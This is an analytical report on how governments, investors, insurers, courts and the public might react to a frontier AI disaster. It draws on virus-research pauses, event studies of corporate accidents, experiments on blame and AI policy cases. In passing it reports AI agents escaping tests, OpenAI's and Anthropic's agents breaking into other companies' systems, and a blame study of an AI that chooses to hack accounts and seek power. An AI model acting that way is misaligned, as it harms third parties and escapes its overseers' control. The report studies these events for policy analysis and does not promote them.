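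A frontier AI accident most clearly comes from the research itself when a model escapes during testing. OpenAI twice paused some of its own training in 2026 after such incidents. Officials might halt training even after a customer misuses a model, since in 2014 they stopped one kind of research because of accidents in another. They are most likely to do this when the research they would stop is already controversial, as training more capable models is.

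The government has less power over AI research than over biomedical research. NIH stopped virologists by withholding money, which would barely affect AI companies that raise their own. Even the 2026 pathogen policy doesn't reach everyone, and by its own account, stopping all such research in the United States would require a law from Congress. A law that gave an AI agency a power like the FDA's to suspend trials would work much better. Enforcement might then be fairly easy, because few companies train frontier models and they need enormous data centres. By contrast, when NIH began its 2014 pause, it had to write to the leaders of 18 projects and work out with each which experiments counted.

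Defining which research to stop could be harder for AI. The 2014 pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make a virus more dangerous. AI developers often cannot predict what abilities a larger model will have, so they could easily dispute whether a similar rule applied to them. A limit based on computing power would be clearer, but it would also stop some harmless projects, as the 2025 suspension apparently did with some tuberculosis research.

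The biggest difference between the pause on virus research and a halt to AI development is that AI companies depend on their research commercially. The virologists lost some experiments but could spend their grants on other work, and no company's share price depended on the experiments. Even if an AI company kept serving customers during a halt, it would expect rivals to catch up, and its investors have paid for the next model as well as the current one. Nearly half the paused virus projects won exemptions even without commercial backing. AI companies that supply the armed forces would have a good chance of winning exemptions on national security grounds.

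Scientists have also asked for a pause in AI development, with much less success than Berg. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading laboratory stopped. Berg's group asked a small profession to delay a few experiments, and most people in that profession worked at universities with similar rules and shared funders. An AI laboratory that stops alone may lose its customers and some of its researchers to competitors that continue.

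## How investors react to corporate disasters

Frontier AI companies depend on investors to pay for each new generation of chips, so frightened investors could slow frontier work by withholding money, even without a new law. Share prices also give an early hint of what investors expect governments to do. Economists have measured how share prices moved after many explosions, spills and scandals, and the average loss is usually much smaller than one would expect from the headlines.

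### How an event study works

A share may fall on the day of an accident for some unrelated reason, such as a rise in interest rates. An event study tries to remove such influences. Researchers first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, usually from several months of trading before the event. They use this relationship to work out the return they would have expected on each day after the event, and subtract it from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return:

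**abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

The share's sensitivity, β, is how far the share normally moves when the market moves 1 percent. Its average daily drift, α, is usually close to zero. Suppose the market falls 1 percent on the day of an accident and a share with a sensitivity of 1.2 falls 6 percent. The expected return is −1.2 percent, so the abnormal return is −4.8 percent. If the next day's abnormal return is −1 percent, the two-day total is −5.8 percent.

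Researchers then ask whether chance could explain the result. If the share's daily return typically differs from its expected return by about 2 percent, a gap of 4.8 percent would be unusual but not extraordinary. Averaging over many accidents gives a clearer answer if the accidents are independent.

A flawed statistical test can show a market reaction where there was none. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* examined cyberattacks from 2012 to 2022. The losses added up to $277 billion and looked highly significant under the usual tests. But those tests underestimate the role of chance, because attacks make share prices more volatile and one attack can move many companies' shares at once. After corrections for both problems, there was no statistically significant loss across the sample as a whole.

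The size of a company's abnormal loss also depends on what its shares are compared with. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel that lifts the shares of its rival AMD. An industry index that includes AMD would then rise because of Intel's trouble, making Intel's abnormal loss look larger than it was.

### What a disaster costs the company at fault

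The broadest evidence comes from the chemical industry. *How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) examined 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries worldwide between 1990 and 2005. Half killed or seriously injured someone, and a quarter released toxic substances. The companies lost an average of 1.3 percent of their market value over the next two days.

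Shareholders lost much more in severe accidents. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna estimate that they lost about $164 million for each casualty, and a further $1 billion if the accident released toxic substances. Without deaths or lasting pollution, even a spectacular accident may cost shareholders little. The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England was one of the largest in peacetime Europe, but it killed nobody. *The Buncefield oil depot explosion* found an average abnormal return of only −0.58 percent for the four oil companies involved.

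Investors can sometimes identify the responsible company within hours. *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) examines trading on the day of the Challenger accident. Shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, closed down about 12 percent, while those of the other three main contractors fell about 2 to 3 percent. More than four months later, the official inquiry blamed a booster joint. Investors had only a few companies to consider, all publicly traded. After an AI disaster, they might have to divide the blame among a developer, a cloud provider and a customer that had changed the model's settings.

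First reactions can also be far too small. BP's shares barely moved in the two days after the Deepwater Horizon exploded, when the leak seemed minor, but by late June 2010 they had lost about half their value. By contrast, Volkswagen lost about a third of its value in the first two trading days after American regulators accused it in September 2015 of cheating on diesel emissions tests. Investors knew almost at once that the cheating was deliberate and affected hundreds of thousands of American cars. An AI disaster whose cause took months to establish would probably follow BP's pattern more closely.

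### When rivals lose and when they gain

Contagion is the spread of losses from the company that had the disaster to others in its industry. For frontier AI, contagion matters more than the loss at one company, because investors who abandoned one laboratory might give their money to another.

After Three Mile Island, investors sold shares in many utilities that had nothing to do with the accident. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) describes a dramatic effect on share returns throughout the electricity industry. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) found abnormal losses, particularly at companies that had nuclear plants or planned to build them. It links these losses to politics, because the accident increased public concern and regulatory activity.

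Aktar's *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents* adds that American utilities lost more if they relied heavily on nuclear power, already had problems with their regulator, or ran plants near large populations. No American utility used Chernobyl's reactor design, so fear of an identical accident cannot easily explain these losses.

Share prices don't reliably predict how governments will respond to a disaster. In the first week after Fukushima, shares in nuclear utilities suffered abnormal losses in Japan, France and Germany, but showed no detectable effect in the United States. Investors were right about Germany, which closed reactors, and about the United States, which did not. But they also sold French utilities, although France at first ordered only a safety review.

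The gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) studied 47 other chemical companies and found that their shares also fell. Companies that had disclosed more about environmental matters in their earlier financial reports lost less. The paper suggests that investors took such disclosures as a sign that a company was already managing its exposure to future regulation.

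Customers can also spread losses to a company's competitors. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that Volkswagen's scandal cost other German carmakers billions of dollars in American sales. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to BMW or Mercedes-Benz, but more lost faith in German cars generally.

But a disaster can also help rivals. *Do industrial incidents in the chemical sector create equity market contagion?* (2015) found that American chemical companies lost value when a competitor's accident caused ten or more deaths and injuries, and gained value after smaller accidents. A small accident may look like one company's carelessness and send customers to its rivals, whereas a large one makes new rules for the whole industry more likely.

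*Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) is the standard account of how one company's failure can hurt or help its competitors. When a company announced its bankruptcy, its competitors lost 1 percent of their value on average. They lost more in heavily indebted industries and in industries where the companies' shares normally moved together. In industries with little debt and only a few large companies, competitors gained value, presumably because they could take over the failed company's customers.

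Frontier AI fits both descriptions. A few companies dominate it, so if customers stopped trusting one, the others could pick up a lot of business. But the companies use similar methods, their shares tend to move together, and some of their suppliers have borrowed heavily. If an accident looked like one company's mistake, money and researchers would probably move to its rivals, and the world would lose little frontier work. Contagion would be much more likely after a loss of control that exposed a flaw in how every company trains its models.

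### Share prices after AI incidents

Event studies of AI failures are few and mostly concern minor harm. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Losses were larger for small companies and for more recent failures. Inaccurate results did the most damage, followed by safety, privacy and fairness problems, which suggests that investors care most about whether a product works.

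*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21 percent, which would be much larger than the average loss after a chemical explosion. But it covers only five American companies, so one or two collapses could account for most of the figure. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13 percent over three days.

The incidents of July 2026 were more relevant, although nobody died in them. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI had no listed shares, so Microsoft, which owns a stake in it, is probably the best substitute.

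Reuters' *Wall St ends higher on chip stocks recovery; earnings in focus* (2026) reports that American shares rose that day and an index of chipmakers gained 5.2 percent. Microsoft fell 1.9 percent on July 22, according to Couto's *US Stocks Close Lower Ahead of Big Tech Earnings* (2026). If Microsoft normally moves in step with the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, its abnormal return was about −1.4 percent. But Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, fell more than Microsoft, and Couto links the weakness in software shares to Alphabet's upcoming results. The broader Nasdaq Composite lost 2.15 percent on July 23, which CommBank's *Wall Street Investors digest tech earnings* (2026) attributes to renewed concern about AI spending.

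Earlier bad news about OpenAI's business had a clearer effect. In April, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had missed internal targets for users and revenue. Shares in Oracle, which relies on OpenAI for much of its planned cloud business, fell 4.1 percent, according to The Star's *Nasdaq, S&P 500 fall on AI concerns before Big Tech earnings* (2026).

Cybersecurity companies may have benefited from the July incidents, but their stocks had begun rallying well before then. Bloomberg Law's *AI Fuels $280 Billion Cybersecurity Rally as Earnings Test Looms* (2026) puts CrowdStrike's gain in May alone at 64 percent. The Next Web's *Cybersecurity stocks hit record highs, and one analyst target lasted a morning* reports that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks reached record highs on August 10, after a week of argument about AI agents at an industry conference.

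Anthropic's share offering suggests that break-ins by the company's own models, which it had disclosed that summer, did not put investors off. On November 19 it raised about $81 billion, in what AP's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) calls the largest initial public offering on record, and the shares rose 17 percent on their first day. They fell below the offer price within a week, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), then recovered to about 45 percent above it by December 4. Buyers may have thought that the break-ins hardly mattered, or they may have expected a lower price to compensate them for the risk. The offering does not show which explanation is right, and it reveals little about how investors would react to an AI disaster that killed people.

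### The sell-off of November 5

AI shares crashed in the autumn of 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's offering, but no AI disaster set off the fall. Democrats had just won control of Congress and many governorships. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the crash to midterm voters' support for limits on data centres, and *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) connects it to the Democratic victories. Companies that rent out AI chips had also found it harder to borrow since interest rates rose in late summer, according to *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026), and investors doubted that enormous spending on AI would pay off.

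| Shares | July 22, the day after OpenAI's disclosure | November 5, after the midterm elections |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.1% | −4.4% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −0.5% | −6.4% |
| Chipmakers' index | +0.4% | −12% |
| Nvidia | +2.3% | −9% |
| AMD | +1.4% | −17% |
| Microsoft | −1.9% | −3.6% |
| Alphabet | −1.5% | −2.2% |

Shares in the companies that would lose most from delays in building data centres fell furthest. Nebius, which rents out computing power, fell 15 percent. Alphabet, which has other large businesses and plenty of cash, fell half as much as the S&P 500. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten around 30 percent of the American data-centre capacity due to open in 2028.

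An ordinary event study might not detect such a crash at Nvidia. If the company's shares normally moved 1.4 percent for each 1 percent move in the Nasdaq 100, their expected return on November 5 was about −9 percent and their abnormal return was almost zero. AI companies make up so much of the index that subtracting the market's movement also removes much of the effect of bad news about AI. After a real AI disaster, researchers would need a comparison group with little connection to AI.

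Investors reacted much more strongly to a possible limit on construction than they had to agents breaking into a company, so the sell-off is better evidence of how they respond to politics than of how they respond to disasters. If a disaster convinced them that such limits were coming, AI shares could fall sharply before any legislature voted.

### How expensive money could slow training

A lower share price makes raising money more expensive, but the effect on a rich company can be modest. Suppose a laboratory worth $1.6 trillion wants to raise $80 billion by selling new shares. It must issue new shares equal to 5 percent of its existing shares. If a disaster cuts the laboratory's value by 20 percent, that figure rises to 6.25 percent. The existing owners would dislike this, but they would probably accept it to keep the laboratory competitive.

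Companies that depend on debt are much more exposed. The Straits Times reports that on November 5, insuring the debt of CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI chips, cost a record 12.7 percent of the insured amount per year. Lenders facing that risk would demand very high interest or refuse to lend. Trouble at one borrower can also spread to others. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* found that companies paid more for loans in the two years surrounding a rival's bankruptcy, especially when several rivals failed around the same time. The increase was smaller in industries with few competitors.

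This is probably the strongest way for investors to slow frontier work, because the suppliers' data centres provide much of the computing power for training. The effect would be slow at first, since finished data centres would keep running, and it could reverse within months if confidence returned.

Share prices could even rise after a rule that slowed frontier work. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's shares had fallen 21 percent that year by late July, on concerns that the company was falling behind despite planning to spend more than $190 billion on equipment and buildings. A limit on training that applied to every competitor would let Microsoft spend less without falling further behind. A laboratory that depended on selling ever more capable models would have much more to lose.

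### Insurance

Insurers could refuse to cover harm from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A hospital whose policy contained such an exclusion might stop using AI to advise patients. But developers can generally train a model without insurance. Exclusions would therefore restrict deployment much more than frontier development, although developers would lose revenue from customers who stopped using AI.

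Governments have also intervened to keep industries running when insurers withdrew. Within a week of September 11, insurers said they would cancel most of airlines' cover for damage on the ground from war or terrorism. Congress quickly let the government provide that cover, and airlines kept flying. Similarly, an American law has capped nuclear companies' liability for an accident since 1957, which made private insurance possible.

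Capped liability also helps explain why insurers suffered little from Three Mile Island. Davidson and Thornton (1985), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns*, found no significant loss for shareholders of companies in the pool that insured the plant. Insurance is therefore a weak constraint on frontier AI work unless the law requires it for training, and even then a government that wanted the work to continue could provide the insurance itself.

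### Disclosure and shareholder lawsuits

Listed companies in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. A harm that is terrible for its victims may be too small relative to the revenue of a company like Alphabet to count as important to investors.

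Disclosure may still change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial reports. They also cite evidence that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk, much as chemical companies with fuller disclosures lost less after Bhopal. A company could therefore warn investors about a danger, continue its frontier work and face a milder market reaction if the danger became real. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, has warned in its prospectus that public hostility could lead to "restrictions or prohibitions" on AI, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*.

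Anthropic's listing brings one leading laboratory under these rules, but the rules barely specify how quickly it must report an AI incident. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies report important AI incidents promptly, much as a 2023 rule requires them to report serious cyberattacks within four days. Such a rule would inform investors sooner, but it would slow training only if they then sold their shares or pressed the company to change course.

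Shareholders can sue if a company misled them and its shares fell when the truth emerged. Both sides use event studies to argue over how much of the fall the company must pay for, so the measurement problems that Brattle describes can affect the size of a settlement. The threat of a lawsuit gives executives a reason to be careful about what they say, but they can often satisfy the law by describing a risk accurately without reducing it.

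Claims from victims could cost much more. But BP's $20.8 billion settlement was only about a quarter of what Anthropic raised in a single offering, and Union Carbide paid $470 million for Bhopal. A court order to stop training would slow frontier work more than a settlement of either size, unless the developer was too small to pay. Investors would also have less reason to fear a large payout if courts held the customer that used the model liable rather than the company that trained it.

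## Who is blamed when an AI system causes harm

When a frontier model harms people, several parties are usually involved. A developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a product or service, and a user tells it what to do. A government that blames one of them may leave the others alone. It is more likely to consider limits on training if people blame the model itself or its developer.

In experiments, people tend to hold a human responsible when they cannot tell what the AI system did. They blame the system more when they know that the system itself chose the harmful act.

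### When a person and a machine share control

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Cars with shared control had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was steering safely until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who made the mistake, and they blamed machines about as much as people.

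In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. Participants blamed the machine less if the other driver was human. A machine that was the main driver got an average blame rating of 68 out of 100 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a person, even though it did the same thing in both stories. The effect disappeared when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries might be too lenient on the makers of shared-control cars, and that national safety laws may be needed.

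*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in office work. In four studies, about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. Participants rated the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The standardised effects ranged from 0.24 to 0.71, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

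Participants did this even when they imagined themselves as the human member, although people usually try to avoid blame. They seemed to think the AI had less freedom to act differently. All four studies involved bank loans and none was preregistered, so the size of the effect in other settings is uncertain.

### When the AI chooses the harm

People judge an AI system more harshly when a story makes clear that it chose to do wrong. Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments about an AI and a person involved in hacking bank accounts (*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 2026). Participants rated each one's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

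| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| User asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| AI tells a person to hack accounts | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |

In the third story, the AI decided for itself to seek power and stole money to get it. Many AI safety researchers would find this far more alarming than an AI that picks a criminal way to do an innocent task, but participants blamed the two about equally. Each version had only 50 to 60 participants, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, an AI that tried to seize power might not provoke much more public anger than one that was merely reckless.

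Another experiment added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, a malicious user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI despite tests showing that it could attack banks. Participants judged that the developer and the user caused the theft about equally, though they blamed the user more. In the other version, the user asked only for money, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants judged that the developer caused the theft about as much as the AI that did the hacking.

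Participants rated the developer similarly in both versions, so a company that never looks for a danger may gain little by claiming ignorance. Mentioning the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Carro and Lagnado did not test a developer that had taken reasonable care, as any real company would claim to have done.

These results are compatible with those of Nyilasy and colleagues. The bank employees' story left the cause unclear, while the hacking stories specified who had decided what. After a real disaster, people would probably hear an unclear account of the cause at first and learn who had decided what only once investigators had finished.

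### Blame that a court cannot assign to a machine

A court cannot make an AI system pay damages, so jurors who would like to assign fault to it must assign that fault to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who receives it by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each. The cases came from a set that included a fake kidnapping and an AI that deleted business data. Participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. About 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

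The researchers then told participants that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had first given 10 percent to the victim, 40 percent to the deployer (the company that ran the AI), 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, raising it to 55 percent. Another blamed the deployer less than before, lowering its share to 30 percent and raising the victim's to 25 percent and the user's to 45 percent.

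In 73 percent of the cases in which participants had blamed the AI, they shifted a noticeable part of its share of the blame to the user or the victim. That figure includes people who increased everyone else's share in proportion. Under a stricter test that corrects for such increases, the user or the victim received extra blame in 27 percent of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues treat the developer and the deployer as one party, because the two can agree by contract how to split the cost. Their results therefore show how a company could escape blame, but not whether blame would extend beyond a deployer to the company that trained the model.

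Legislators can partly overrule jurors' instincts about blame. The EU will apply strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to AI products released on or after December 9, 2026. Such a rule would make companies pay for more of the harm without limiting what they can train.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the people working with it often take the blame, even though they had little control over what went wrong. Blaming them protects the reputation of the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

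At Three Mile Island, the operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps. They thought there was too much water in the system, and the control room had no gauge that directly showed how much there was. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The official inquiry criticised the control room's design but concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor had it not been for the human failures.

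Safety rules can make it more likely that the human operator is blamed. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 handed control back to the pilots, who failed to recover from a stall, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Regulators certify autopilots on the assumption that a pilot can take over if given enough time. Under that standard the autopilot had worked, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed.

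Elish also describes a case where the manufacturer was blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Its display wrongly showed that no dose had been delivered, so the technicians could not have known about the overdoses. The public also did not hear about the accidents until almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed immediately after a sudden and heavily publicised accident. An AI disaster would be an accident of this kind.

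### Tempe, Key Largo and Minab

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her six seconds before the crash, but the software did not calculate that emergency braking was needed until 1.3 seconds before it. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking in self-driving mode, and the system was not designed to alert the safety driver. Police said the driver had been streaming a television show, but she told investigators she had been watching the car's control screen.

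After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators described the software's failures two months later. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber still stopped testing its cars on public roads for about nine months after the crash, which suggests that a developer may pause risky work even if prosecutors charge someone else.

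A jury divided the fault in a later case involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention. In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for a dropped phone, ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

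The verdict would cost Tesla far more than its one-third share of the blame suggests. That share of the compensation came to about $43 million, but the jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 and rejected Tesla's argument that the driver deserved sole blame.

Tesla has appealed, with support from several states and business groups. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) argues that no car in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of such reckless driving, and that large verdicts will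 discourage companies from adding safety technology. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

Even if Tesla loses, the verdict would mostly affect finished products. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have limited where drivers could use Autopilot, monitored them with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla could make all three changes while continuing to develop more capable driving software.

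The deadliest of these cases has so far produced the least agreement about blame. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The American military was using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helped it hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

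Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Even the charge of over-reliance on AI is mainly a criticism of how the military used the system. It is a reason to check targets more strictly, which would not require any developer to slow its training.

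### When nobody can show what the AI did

Investigators might never learn that AI had helped someone make a pathogen. A virus designed with AI may look no different from one that evolved naturally or that a skilled scientist made without AI. The best evidence would probably be a developer's record of the attacker's questions, but some companies soon delete conversations unless their systems flag them as dangerous. A conversation that got past the model's safeguards might not have been flagged either. The attacker could also spread the questions across several accounts, or use a downloaded model that no company monitors.

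AI use is easier to detect in some cyberattacks. Hackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, and the speed at which they rewrote their code was a clear sign that they had used AI.

People may also suspect AI when there is little evidence that it caused the harm. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

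AI contributed indirectly, because organisations were rushing to patch security flaws it had found, and hurried patches can break things. The director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to this kind of patching. If such a patch shut down a hospital and patients died, the public would probably blame the hospital or its software supplier. The AI developer could say that its model had helped by finding the flaw.

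### What would turn blame towards frontier AI

If an AI agent escaped from a developer's own test and did serious harm, there would be few people to blame besides the developer. Nobody would have told the agent to cause the harm, and no customer would have been using it. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, and California has sued OpenAI over a break-in by its agents. In both cases, the plaintiffs similarly blamed the company that built and ran the system.

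| Case | Was a person directing or supervising the AI? | Who ran it? | Could outsiders see its records? | Main target of blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Yes, a safety driver | Developer | Yes, within two months | Safety driver |
| Key Largo | Yes, the driver | Customer | Yes, after a dispute in court | Driver, then Tesla |
| Minab | Yes, according to Anthropic | Military | No | The military's intelligence and use of AI |
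| AI-assisted pathogen (imagined) | Yes, the attacker | Attacker or developer | Perhaps not | Probably the attacker |
| Agent that escapes a test (imagined) | Not closely | Developer | Only if the developer shares them | Probably the developer |

The Tempe case suggests that a developer can escape blame even when it runs the system and investigators have the data. Uber had employed someone to sit in the car and prevent a crash. An AI company that assigned one engineer to watch hundreds of agents might be able to blame that engineer in the same way. Laws that require a human to approve an AI system's decisions could also unintentionally shift blame to someone who had too little time or information to refuse.

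Records matter most when they show the AI choosing a harmful act that nobody asked for, as in Carro and Lagnado's second story. But the developer usually holds these records and may not want to share them. In the Key Largo case, an independent researcher recovered crash data after Tesla had told the victims' lawyers it did not exist, and the judge later penalised the company for deliberate violations, Electrek reports. Requiring AI companies to preserve their logs and give them to investigators quickly could therefore strongly affect who is blamed.

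If the same failure happened at several companies, each would find it harder to call the problem one engineer's mistake. People may generalise even from a single case. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that people judge all AIs for the actions of one. Even so, they might not want to restrict every company that builds AI systems.

An attacker or a careless operator could well take most of the blame in a typical disaster. Most AI systems still have a user, and participants in Carro and Lagnado's study blamed a malicious user nearly twice as much as the AI that carried out the order. If a hostile government was behind the attack, it would probably draw even more of the blame. Developers would also have the money and the motive to keep attention on the attacker, much as Tesla has tried to keep it on the driver.

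This argument is convincing for misuse and for accidents in workplaces with trained staff, but much weaker for a loss of control during a developer's own test. It may also weaken as AI agents work for longer without supervision, because fewer people will be close enough to be blamed. Governments can also restrict an industry that few people blame. Americans blamed the hijackers for September 11, but Congress still imposed strict rules on airports and airlines.

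## Government responses to harms from AI products, 2023 to 2025

By the end of 2025, governments had responded to several harms from AI products. None of these harms came close to an AI disaster, but officials had to choose which stage of AI development to restrict, as they would after a disaster.

The table covers eight of the best-known cases. For each, it lists the main official response, how long after the event it came, the stage of AI development it restricted, and whether the restriction was still in force in December 2026. The possible stages are training, internal testing and use, release, and use by customers. An inquiry or hearing counts as a response but not as a restriction.

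| Event | Main response | Delay | Stage restricted | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data leak, March 2023 | Italian order to stop processing Italians' data | 10 days | Customer use | No, access returned after four weeks |
| Fake nude images of schoolgirls, October 2023 | Take It Down Act | About 19 months | Customer use | Yes |
| Cruise robotaxi crash, October 2023 | California suspended two permits | 22 days | Driverless road tests and customer use | Cruise closed before regaining them |
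| Fake Biden robocall, January 2024 | Federal ruling on AI voices | 18 days | Customer use | Yes |
| Suicide of Sewell Setzer, February 2024 | California's SB 243 | About 19 months | Customer use | Yes |
| Release of DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | Blocks on the app and bans on government devices | 10 days | Customer use | Partly |
| Suicide of Adam Raine, April 2025 | Federal inquiry into chatbots | 5 months | None | No restriction |
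| Anthropic's espionage report, November 2025 | Congressional hearing | 5 weeks | None | No restriction |

None of the eight responses limited the training of models. The four restrictions that agencies imposed under existing powers all came within about three weeks. The two new laws each took about 19 months, long enough for a leading developer to release several new models. No American agency has clear legal power over training, so a limit on it would probably take about as long as the new laws did.

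Older cases look similar. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argued that high-profile incidents had driven changes in AI policy. Their examples all concern particular uses of AI: sorting British visa applications, analysing job interviews and running bots that pose as people online.

### Orders under existing powers

European privacy law let Italy's data protection authority act quickly against ChatGPT. On March 20, 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed payment information from 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2023). Ten days later the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The authority acted partly because of the leak, but it also objected to the lack of age checks and to how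 OpenAI justified training on personal data.

*ChatGPT* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023), published on April 12, set out the authority's terms for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and ask Italian users to confirm that they were adults. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or its "legitimate interest" instead. Of the eight responses, this one came closest to restricting training, but it left OpenAI free to train new models. ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of April, DW reports.

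Many Italians probably kept using ChatGPT while it was blocked. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools that get around internet blocks rose.

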